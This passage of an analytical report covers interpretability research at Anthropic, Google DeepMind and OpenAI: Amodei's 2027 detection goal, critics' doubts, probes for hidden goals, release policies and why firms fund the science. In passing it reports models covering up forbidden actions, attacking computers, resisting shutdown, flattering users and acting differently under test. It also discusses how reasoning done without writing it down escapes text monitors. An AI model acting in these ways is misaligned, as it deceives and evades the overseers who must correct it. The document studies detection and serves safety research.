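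Gao's argument for full understanding applies here to cases unlike the training examples. If researchers knew what a probe's direction represents, they could better predict its failures on such cases. OpenAI's random 5% sample is a way to look for these failures without knowing what the direction represents.

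## Anthropic's 2027 target and its December 2026 change of priorities

A probe can detect only the kind of problem its designers had in mind. Anthropic's goal for interpretability was much broader. In April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In December 2026, the company's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed.

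### Amodei's case for a brain scan

Amodei thinks many of the risks of AI arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Testing its behavior is a poor way to find out, which he compares to asking people whether they are terrorists. Opacity also keeps the debate about these risks from being resolved. In 2025 nobody had solid evidence of a model doing either in a real-world setting, so people relied on theoretical arguments that some found compelling and others laughable. Opacity makes misuse harder to prevent too. Developers learn that a jailbreak exists only when someone finds it, but if they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

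Amodei's remedy is a checkup for models, like a medical MRI scan. It would be very likely to reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's general strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, train it further and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after prescribing a drug to see whether it is working. Amodei thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

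In a footnote, Amodei adds that the scan must stay independent of the training. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a commercial model directly on what the scan measures, because the model might learn to pass without improving. Even consulting the scan too often weakens it. Suppose a scan wrongly passes 5% of bad models, and a company keeps changing its training until a version passes. If it tries 30 versions, all of them bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 79%. Goodfire's later experiment, in which a probe's results influenced training, used the method he warns against, though only on small research models.

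### A goal for 2027 and a bet on the 2030s

In the same essay, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. This forecast is compatible with the 2027 target, because detecting most problems is easier than diagnosing very advanced systems, and a company can aim to beat its own forecast. But the 2027 target seems to be based more on the urgency of the problem than on the state of the research. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work.

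The research had a long way to go. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the team had found about 3% of the concepts. But his count included dead features, which made up 65% of Sonnet's largest dictionary. Without them, the share falls to about 1%.

The goal is hard to judge, partly because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. More seriously, researchers can't tell whether a tool has found most of a model's problems unless they planted the problems themselves.

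### Commercial advantage and an appeal to rivals

Amodei openly made a commercial case for interpretability. He wrote that many companies in finance and safety-critical industries don't use AI because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. The law also requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which an opaque model can't help them do. Anthropic would therefore try to use interpretability "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into their own programs, and told any competitor who didn't want Anthropic to have this advantage to invest as well.

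He was right that banks would take an interest. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. However, a bank that develops its own method has less reason to pay Anthropic for one.

OpenAI's later actions fit the appeal only in part. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire. But *How we measure alignment* lists three approaches OpenAI invests in: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehavior. Interpretability isn't on the list, though the company's probes may contribute to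 the observations. OpenAI also uses behavior alone to study whether models act differently when tested. In one comparison, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. This somewhat surprised the researchers, who would have expected better behavior in the tests.

Amodei asked less of governments than of companies. He wanted rules requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He thought it was too early to require scans, because the techniques were too undeveloped for anyone to know what a law should demand. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because democratic countries with a lead of one or two years could use some of that time to make interpretability work.

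### Nanda's doubts and a stronger objection

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda argued that no current line of research would produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. He was giving his own view, not Google DeepMind's, and he included methods that don't look inside the model, such as honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model into revealing its intentions. Nanda thinks people often see interpretability as the only right approach because they hold behavioral methods to a stricter standard than they apply to interpretability. He still considers interpretability research worth funding as one of several layers of defense.

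Nanda was blunter in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Wiblin, the host, summarizes Nanda's view as that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't being deceptive, but he didn't expect anything else to guarantee this either, as shown by a passage that a reader posted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He didn't want listeners to conclude that the field should shrink.

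It is difficult to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, because a researcher would need a description of the model complete enough to rule deception out. By Anthropic's own measurements, the Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Amodei's optimism rests on Olah's work, but Hyperdimensional quotes Olah as warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter."

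Ten days after Nanda's post, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) went further. Nanda expects interpretability to be a useful tool that will never be reliable enough. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Hiscott argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behavior because the field wrongly assumed that researchers can explain a network by taking it apart. They open with Google DeepMind's decision of March 2025. The newsletter edition describes this as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability as a whole, while the version on AI Frontiers correctly limits it to sparse autoencoders.

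Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the field had provided no insight is too strong. Two months earlier, Anthropic had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line, which the company's researchers hadn't expected. But Hendrycks and Hiscott were right that researchers had struggled to put such findings to use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model reported different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. Researchers then gave up hope of finding a single technique that would explain everything.

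Defenders of the field mostly replied that it was needed. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, gives the example of a ChatGPT update from April 2025 that flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, and the company learned of it from users. The example shows that a company can change a model without knowing what it has changed, but not that interpretability would have caught the problem. Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized in August 2025. He thought the number of success stories was rising fast, even though people in the field were used to skepticism and dismissal.

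Cammarata's October 2026 essay could weaken the objection that researchers can't explain a network by taking it apart, since doing so would be much easier if most neurons had one main function. People disagreed about how much difference the essay had made. Zvi quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI employees outside interpretability were ecstatic about it, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was only fine.

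### What a clean result is worth

Most of these objections concern the word "reliably" in Amodei's goal. An unreliable tool can still be useful if it sometimes finds a real problem that researchers can confirm by other means. A company that wants to release a model needs a reliable one, because it also has to trust the tool when the tool finds nothing.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the tool never raises a false alarm. The table shows how much a clean result reduces that chance.

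| Hidden goals the tool detects | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The 15% is the best result for agents that used a natural language autoencoder, without training data, to investigate a model with a planted motive. The 58% is the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, which did not use activations. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the tools, but neither is close to the last row. If a tool that detects 15% of hidden goals finds nothing, the company has learned little about whether the model has one.

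An alarm from that tool would still be valuable. Real tools raise false alarms, so auditors have to confirm what the tools find, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training examples. On this evidence, Nanda is right about reliability, and Hendrycks and Hiscott underestimated how useful the tools could become.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* pointed out that someone who finds a deceptive model may also have to convince other people, and doubted that evidence from inside the model would do so. Amodei, by contrast, had guessed that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. So far the commenter has been closer to the truth, since Anthropic's case that Claude Mythos 5 had been reckless rested mainly on transcripts and behavioral experiments.

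### Lindsey's reasons for the change

In a post on December 3, 2026, Lindsey described how the team's priorities had changed over the previous year. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

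One of Lindsey's reasons is that companies may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads text will miss whatever a model works out without writing it down, so Lindsey considers improving and installing monitors that inspect activations more urgent.

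If a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, companies lose a safeguard they have relied on, even if the model isn't hiding anything. The critics' arguments depended partly on that safeguard. The reader who doubted that internal evidence is persuasive also called monitoring written reasoning a great method "when available". If it becomes less available, interpretability becomes more important even if its tools don't improve. Those tools can't yet fully replace it, because probes are designed to detect known problems and the output of natural language autoencoders includes made-up details.

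Lindsey's next reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability. His team has recently put a lot of work into such investigations, including one of an incident during cybersecurity testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. In April 2025, by contrast, Amodei wrote that no unexpected behavior had yet become a major concern.

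The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. A company that could predict effects like emergent misalignment could fix its training data beforehand, which is better than finding the problem in a finished model.

The post appeared during a wider reorganization at Anthropic. *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026), a Russian news article from the day before, reports that Amodei had delayed the start of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. More than 100 technical employees would move to alignment, cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. The delay can't have caused the interpretability team's change, which began much earlier, but it shows the rest of the company was moving in the same direction.

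Amodei had become more willing to slow AI development. In 2025 he compared efforts to hold back the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. By December 2026 he was proposing laws that would make companies pause training or releasing models above certain levels of ability if their safeguards weren't ready. He had also described a race between interpretability and model intelligence in 2025, and METR had recently estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress in AI capabilities had almost doubled within a year.

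### The basic science that remains

The team now works on monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behavior to its root causes, while continuing basic research on how models think and how they generalize from their training. The natural language autoencoder and the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since improved, suit this program well because they summarize what an activation represents without listing all of a model's parts. This is a partial concession to Hendrycks and Hiscott, since the team no longer has to take a network apart before learning anything about it.

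Some researchers at Anthropic still pursue full decomposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, where each connection means the same thing in every context. A perfect dictionary of features would not be enough, because features that share a small number of dimensions appear connected even when they are unrelated.

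The two-neuron layer from the earlier sections shows how this happens. If an early layer writes the place-name feature along (1, 0) and a later one reads sarcasm along (−0.5, 0.87), the weight of the connection is

(1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5

This number differs from zero only because three features share two dimensions, but a researcher who found it might conclude that place names suppress sarcasm. If place names and sarcasm never appear together, the connection never matters. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had seen that many pairs of connected features were never active together in millions of tokens, but they hadn't shown that these connections were interference.

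To study the problem directly, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and calculated the connections among its tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each connection by how strongly it affects the model's output and whether it helps or harms the model. If a method could identify interference accurately, researchers could delete it and keep only the useful connections. In August 2026 researchers still needed a one-layer network for this work, like the one behind Anthropic's first dictionary, which suggests that full decomposition is far from working on Claude.

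Other researchers are testing small components on safety problems. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses single neurons in open models, which requires no labeled examples or further training. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

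Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test that only asked questions could easily have missed this, because the models' scores had fallen as intended. The finding fits Lindsey's program because it explains how a safeguard works and matters to anyone considering that safeguard now.

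### Where the 2027 target stands

Anthropic now does part of what Amodei described. It examines models' internals in audits before release, although auditors treat the results as leads to confirm rather than as a diagnosis. It no longer treats full decomposition as the main route to the goal, though in 2025 Amodei cited progress on features and circuits as his reason for optimism.

The low success rates on planted goals show that the tools are far from reliably detecting most problems. If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, Anthropic had four weeks left when Lindsey's post appeared, and nothing it had published suggested that it would succeed. If it means by the end of 2027, the company would need to progress much faster than it did between 2025 and 2026.

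Lindsey's program keeps the part of the goal that mattered most to Amodei, finding problems that a model's behavior doesn't reveal. But it replaces a single checkup for most problems with narrower tasks, such as monitoring a training run or explaining an incident. The team's new standard is also easier to meet, because a project can affect safety work without reaching any particular rate of detection. The period of 6 to 18 months, counted from the date of the post, runs from June 2027 to June 2028, so some of the work could meet that standard after the original deadline has passed.

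## What the companies publish, release and withhold

Outsiders who want to check the companies' progress toward such goals depend on what the companies make public. All three describe their interpretability methods in detail and release tools for open models, but none lets the public run those tools on its leading commercial models.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outlets | Its own online journal | Papers and forum posts | Papers and its website |
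| Review | Mostly informal, by readers it invites | Varies; none for forum posts | Conference review for the sparse-circuits paper |
| Released | Code and trained tools for other companies' open models | Dictionaries for its own open Gemma models | The sparse models themselves, and online viewers |
| Kept inside | Dictionaries and language autoencoders for Claude | Probes for Gemini | Tools for GPT-4 and later models |

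### From Distill to a company journal

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* descends from Distill, an online journal known for interactive diagrams. Olah and his colleagues published their work on image networks there between March 2020 and April 2021. Distill sent submissions to outside reviewers, who filled in a standard worksheet. Readers could then raise further concerns, and a serious concern that the author didn't address might appear in the article's margin.

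The journal Distill suspended publication in July 2021 and explained why in an essay that Olah and Cammarata drafted with two others (Distill, 2021). The volunteer editors were exhausted. They sometimes spent more than 50 hours helping an author improve one article, and then had to decide whether to accept it. The editors also published their own articles in Distill, which drew complaints that the journal existed to promote them.

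In the essay, the editors concluded that most researchers should publish their work themselves. Journal reviewers, they argued, have too many papers to read and little incentive to hurry, while authors who ask colleagues for comments want to move quickly, and the colleagues are helping someone they know. The editors accepted that journal review can save readers time, help junior researchers and catch errors, but they doubted that it catches them very effectively.

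When Anthropic's team started the Thread five months later, Anthropic wrote that it would previously have submitted such articles to Distill. But the argument for self-publication is weaker for a company than for an individual scientist. Distill had warned that a paper on one organization's blog can seem to belong to that organization, which discourages outside collaborators. It had suggested giving each paper its own website. Anthropic published the articles itself, without a neutral venue. Colleagues who know the authors may also be slow to say that a project has failed.

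Informal review can still be demanding. Dehaene and Naccache criticized a draft of the workspace paper, and Anthropic's team added experiments in response. Anthropic also published the two reviewers' signed commentary, whereas readers of a conference paper often don't learn what its reviewers objected to. But Anthropic chose these reviewers, and a company can leave out its harshest critics.

The Thread also carries informal updates, which came out monthly in early 2024. Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented the J++ lens in one update, with a request that readers treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind's team uses forums for the same purpose. Smith and seven colleagues reported the team's negative results on sparse autoencoders in a forum post, which they introduced as a collection of findings that they didn't think suited a paper. The team would have had little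 reason to write these findings up if it published only finished papers.

ICML reviewed and accepted the sparse-circuits paper by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. That left open whether the pruned circuits reflect how the full model works, and Drori trained his own models to investigate this. Distill's editors suspected that researchers put more effort into criticism when the question matters to them, and Drori's work fits that view.

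### Gemma Scope

The largest releases come from Google DeepMind, whose Gemma Scope collections consist of dictionaries that anyone can download and run on Google's open models.

| | Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: every layer of the 2B and 9B versions, some layers of the 27B | Gemma 3: every layer of all five sizes, from 270M to 27B |
| Tools | Sparse autoencoders and one set of transcoders | Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and several kinds of multi-layer dictionary |
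| Chat versions | Some layers of one model | All sizes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Data stored | About 22 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used a type of autoencoder that avoids feature shrinkage. If z is a feature's reading, its strength is

f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

where training sets the threshold θ separately for each feature. The penalty depends on how many features are active and ignores how strong they are:

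loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

In the earlier example of a text containing only a place name, the older penalty lowered the feature's strength from 1 to 0.95. The new penalty, with λ again at 0.1, adds 0.1 to the loss at any strength above the feature's threshold. Lowering the strength within that range doesn't reduce the penalty, so the loss is lowest at the correct value of 1.

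Few university groups could have produced the collection. For the 9B model, the activations from 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes at a single location, and the team trained dictionaries at three locations in each of 42 layers. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power that had trained GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues said they released the results because the computation required kept researchers outside industry from using the method ambitiously. They added that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their dictionaries on proprietary models, which made it harder for others to build on that work.

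The second collection draws on work from both competitors. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, adopted Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. These need a lot of computation because every layer can write to every later one, so in a simple implementation, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the computation. The team avoided most of that increase with a variant of code by Leo Gao of OpenAI that skips inactive features. Google DeepMind's official announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), says that new training techniques also fix certain flaws that researchers had found in the first collection. The team's forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, says that one of these techniques reduces a problem called feature absorption.

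By then the team had already given its own research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, as *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges. But the new collection took about five times as much storage as the first, so the team was not just releasing old work. The tool can also be more valuable to outsiders, most of whom can't study Gemini directly, than to Google's own researchers, who can.

The stated purpose of the release was to help the field grow. The forum post says that ARENA, a training course, will replace the 2024 dictionaries in its teaching material with the new ones. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the host said the field had grown in four years from quite a small effort to hundreds of people. Seven of the people Nanda had mentored now work at major AI companies. A larger field also gives companies more trained people to hire. A company benefits when those people learn on its models,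 though competitors can hire them too.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools

Since the Transformer Circuits Thread began, Anthropic has released some of its tools and only described others. In December 2021, it released the code for PySvelte, which makes interactive diagrams, but published only a description of Garcon, its system for studying the internals of large models.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of code for making attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of Anthropic's fellowship program, developed the code, and Decode Research built the version on Neuronpedia. The first demonstrations used Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope, so the public release of Anthropic's method relied partly on Google's model and transcoders. According to Neuronpedia,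 a later version added support for cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic had used on Claude.

Anthropic also released code and trained tools for its 2026 methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code for natural language autoencoders, along with trained autoencoders for several open models. The joint training for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the 576 chip-hours would cost about $1,700, so many university groups could afford to train their own. For the J++ lens, Anthropic released code, trained lenses and a demonstration on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia has become the usual place to try such tools. Its 2026 releases include a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

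OpenAI could release more of what it had studied because its sparse models have no commercial value. Anyone can download one of these models and examine the same weights that Gao and colleagues examined. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced in April that Neuronpedia had also added them. Readers can browse the features of the 2024 GPT-4 dictionary in OpenAI's viewer, but they can't run new text through GPT-4 and read its activations.

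### What outsiders confirmed and corrected

Outside researchers have confirmed some findings. Arora and colleagues found a two-step circuit in Llama much like the one Claude uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and other groups have used the public tools to extend Anthropic's tracing work. Researchers have also improved the methods. The J++ lens incorporates the R-lens, which first appeared on the forum LessWrong. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) builds on Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model.

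Other results made the companies' claims look less impressive. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no reliable rule for most of the working weights in OpenAI's released model, and the experiment with false descriptions on Qwen2.5-7B showed that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true.

Outside researchers can sometimes do a useful check with only a published method, without the trained tools. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common automatic scores are no better for a trained network than for one with random weights. Since a random network has learned nothing, a high score doesn't by itself show that a dictionary has found concepts the network learned. Companies had used such scores to argue that their features were interpretable.

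Google DeepMind's negative results are unusually easy to check. The team ran its comparison on Gemma, partly with dictionaries it had already published, so another group can repeat much of it and try to do better. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so results on another model, such as those reported for GLM-5, do not settle whether the original finding holds.

### Why the tools for Claude stay inside

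Anthropic can't release a natural language autoencoder for Claude without giving away much of Claude. The autoencoder's verbalizer starts as a copy of Claude, so anyone who obtained it would have a model with most of what Claude had learned, possibly without its safeguards. A company that keeps its model's weights secret, whether to prevent misuse or to protect its business, has to keep this tool secret too.

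Sparse autoencoders reveal less, but they do reveal how wide the layer is, because each feature in the dictionary is a direction with as many numbers as the activation. That width is a clue to the model's size, which Templeton and colleagues kept secret for safety and competitive reasons. The dictionary would also be of little use by itself, because an outsider would have no activations to apply it to.

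A company could offer access to a model's activations through a website without releasing its weights. Anthropic's trial of steering for developers came close to this, but it covered only features that the company had selected. A service that returned complete activations would give researchers much more, but it might also help competitors copy the model or help attackers find inputs that escape its monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead begun to admit outsiders of their own choosing, who can check claims that the public can't. METR received employee-level access at Anthropic, and Goodfire's researchers are due to work inside OpenAI.

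### Slower publication at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The company replied that the changes help researchers by giving them clarity early, according to *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the report on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

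The embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, and there is no direct evidence that it affected interpretability. The team kept publishing, including unflattering material on Gemini's resistance to shutdown, its odd outbursts in training and the failure of a standard probe on long prompts. The technical paper for Gemma Scope 2 is dated three months before the public announcement, but preparing such a large release could easily take that long. This record makes a general ban on interpretability papers unlikely. Outsiders can't tell whether the company held back a few, because they don't see the papers it blocks.

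Secrecy can make it harder to recruit researchers, many of whom want to publish. Zeki, a firm that tracks research talent, found that 25% of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the laboratory's stricter publication rules may have weakened one of its main attractions. The timing fits this explanation, but people also change jobs for money or a better chance of success, and the figures cover far more than interpretability researchers.

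Other companies besides Google DeepMind have become more guarded. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that AI companies were keeping research private that they might once have shared, which slowed the exchange of ideas. In interpretability, some ideas still move between companies when people change employers. Fraser-Taliente's co-authors at Anthropic include Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, whose names also appear on earlier OpenAI interpretability papers.

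### Could understanding make models more capable?

A company might also withhold interpretability research because it could speed up AI development. A researcher who learns why a model fails can often improve it, and so can a competitor who reads the paper. If these improvements made models more capable faster than they made them safer, publishing could increase the danger the research was meant to reduce.

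There is some evidence for the first step of this argument. Potts's example of induction heads, which later helped researchers design better networks, began with published research. Anthropic's clearest case is Claude's unexpected replies in Russian, which an auditing tool helped trace to faulty training data. Correcting such data makes the model more predictable and the product better, though the gain was small because it removed a fault without giving Claude a new ability. Making a model easier to interpret can also make it less efficient. OpenAI's sparse models cost far more to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability.

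The companies stress the benefits of sharing in their announcements. Anthropic said it released its tracing tools because understanding of AI lags far behind progress in capabilities, and it hoped more researchers would help close the gap. Neither that announcement nor Google DeepMind's for Gemma Scope 2 discusses whether the tools could advance capabilities more than understanding.

Fear of speeding up AI also doesn't explain very well what the companies withhold. A competitor who wanted to improve its own models would benefit most from methods, and the companies publish those in enough detail for McDougall and colleagues to have built on work from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A dictionary trained on Claude would help that competitor less, because it describes only Claude's activations. If this fear were the main reason for secrecy, one would expect the companies to withhold more of their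 methods. Withholding the tools trained on commercial models makes more sense as a way to protect those models. It also doesn't stop a company from using its own interpretability research to build a more capable model, since the company has both the tools and the training data.

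## What the cases share and which motives explain them

Keeping the tools for Claude and Gemini private protects commercial models, but the problems a company pays researchers to study also show its motives. The table lists each case's problem, hoped-for benefit and result, along with the closest cell in Stokes's scheme.

| Case | Problem chosen | Payoff promised | What arrived | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
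| Feature dictionaries and circuit tracing (Anthropic, 2023–2025) | How a model represents concepts and combines them | Reliable knowledge of whether a model is lying | Readable features and some traced mechanisms | Pasteur, with many experiments close to Bohr |
| Golden Gate Claude (Anthropic, 2024) | How to show the public what a feature does | Wider understanding of the research | A clear demonstration and a limited trial of steering for developers | Edison, if publicity counts as a use |
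| Persona features (OpenAI, 2025) | Why narrow bad training causes broad misbehavior | Early warning during training | A partial explanation and a signal that worked in tests | Pasteur |
| Sparse circuits (OpenAI, 2025) | Whether training can make a network readable | A readable model about as capable as GPT-3 | Readable circuits in very small models | Between Bohr and Pasteur |
| Tests of sparse autoencoders (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Whether dictionaries help detect harmful requests | Detectors that hold up on unfamiliar requests | A simpler probe did better | Edison |
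| Audits and incident investigations (Anthropic, 2025–2026) | Whether good behavior depends on noticing a test | Detection of hidden goals before release | Useful evidence about one model's scores, inconclusive evidence about the incidents | Between Pasteur and Edison |
| Activations as words (Anthropic, 2026) | What a model represents without writing it | Leads for auditors | Some confirmed leads and many invented details | Pasteur for the autoencoders, close to Bohr for the Jacobian lens |
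| Monitoring probes (all three, 2026) | How to detect misuse or misbehavior cheaply | Low-cost monitoring of most traffic | Working monitors | Edison |

Researchers came closest to keeping their promises when they promised something modest. A team building a low-compute detector for one kind of request can soon measure whether it works, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a method can reliably tell when a model is lying. Modest promises are easier to keep in any field, however, so this pattern doesn't show that purely applied research, the kind Edison did, is the better investment.

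The work also moved toward application. The three companies started from different problems, but all now run probes. OpenAI's sparse circuits and Anthropic's comparison of Claude with the brain are later projects that go against this trend, since both are closer to Bohr's pure basic research than much of the earlier work. The companies have added applied research without giving up basic research.

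Hardly any of the promises had a date. Anthropic's 2027 target and its newer standard of 6 to 18 months are exceptions, but each applies to a whole program. The missing dates are weak evidence about motives, because scientists driven by curiosity and people seeking publicity would both avoid deadlines.

### Why a firm would pay for science

Economists have a standard reason to expect companies to do little basic research. Suppose a study costs $5 million and its result is worth $4 million to each of three companies. If all three will get the result no matter who pays, the study is worth $12 million in total, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $1 million. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish their interpretability methods in detail, so each pays for results that its competitors can use.

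In *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?* (1990), the economist Nathan Rosenberg explained why companies fund such work. Problems with a company's own products often lead its researchers to basic questions. Being first can bring an advantage even if others later copy the result, and a company needs its own scientists to judge the value of outside science. Rosenberg's account predicts that a few large firms with secure positions will do most of the research, that their products will raise many of the questions, and that some of the benefits will be unexpected.

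Much of Rosenberg's account fits these cases. Claude's unexpected replies in Russian and Gemini's resistance to shutdown were questions about products, and companies of this size can easily afford to pursue them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* puts the money that went into the whole field after early successes with features at tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But Rosenberg's account does not explain how Anthropic's program began, because the team was publishing in December 2021, when the company had no model on sale and no market position to protect.

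*Absorptive Capacity* (Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, 1990) develops the point about judging outside science. Absorptive capacity is a company's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and Cohen and Levinthal argued that it depends on what the company's staff already know. Suppose outside findings would be worth $20 million to a company that could use them all. If the company might use a tenth of them without specialists and half with a research team, the team would be worth $8 million before it discovered anything itself. On this view, leaks can encourage research, because a company has to do some research of its own to benefit from everyone else's.

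The theory therefore predicts that interpretability teams will borrow quickly from one another, and they do. Google DeepMind built its second Gemma Scope collection partly with a method from Anthropic and code from OpenAI, and Anthropic's latest lens incorporates one that first appeared on a forum. A company can absorb knowledge without giving away dictionaries as expensive to train as Gemma Scope's. But if the release helps outsiders produce more findings, Google has more to absorb, so the release is compatible with the theory.

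In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Scott Stern (2004) compared job offers that individual biologists had received from several employers. Comparing offers to the same person controls for ability, since the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom. He found that employers who let scientists publish tended to offer less money. If AI researchers also value publishing, a company that allows it can pay lower salaries or attract better people for the same salary, and one that restricts it will lose staff.

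The departures from Google DeepMind after it tightened its publication rules are consistent with this, but people leave for many reasons. Anthropic's summary for general readers of its 2024 dictionary-learning research ended with job openings, so the company used published science to recruit. Its founders also present their devotion to its mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talent, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the company's prospectus. In the prospectus, the company also warns that drifting from the mission could damage the culture behind its success.

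A commentator quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* makes a similar point less kindly, saying that Anthropic sells researchers "the creation of a machine god" along with a reputation for caring about the dangers. Neither source compares salaries, so they don't test Stern's main prediction. The appeal is also somewhat different. Stern's biologists gave up money for the freedom to do science, while Anthropic appeals to people who want AI to turn out well, though an interpretability team can attract both kinds of people.

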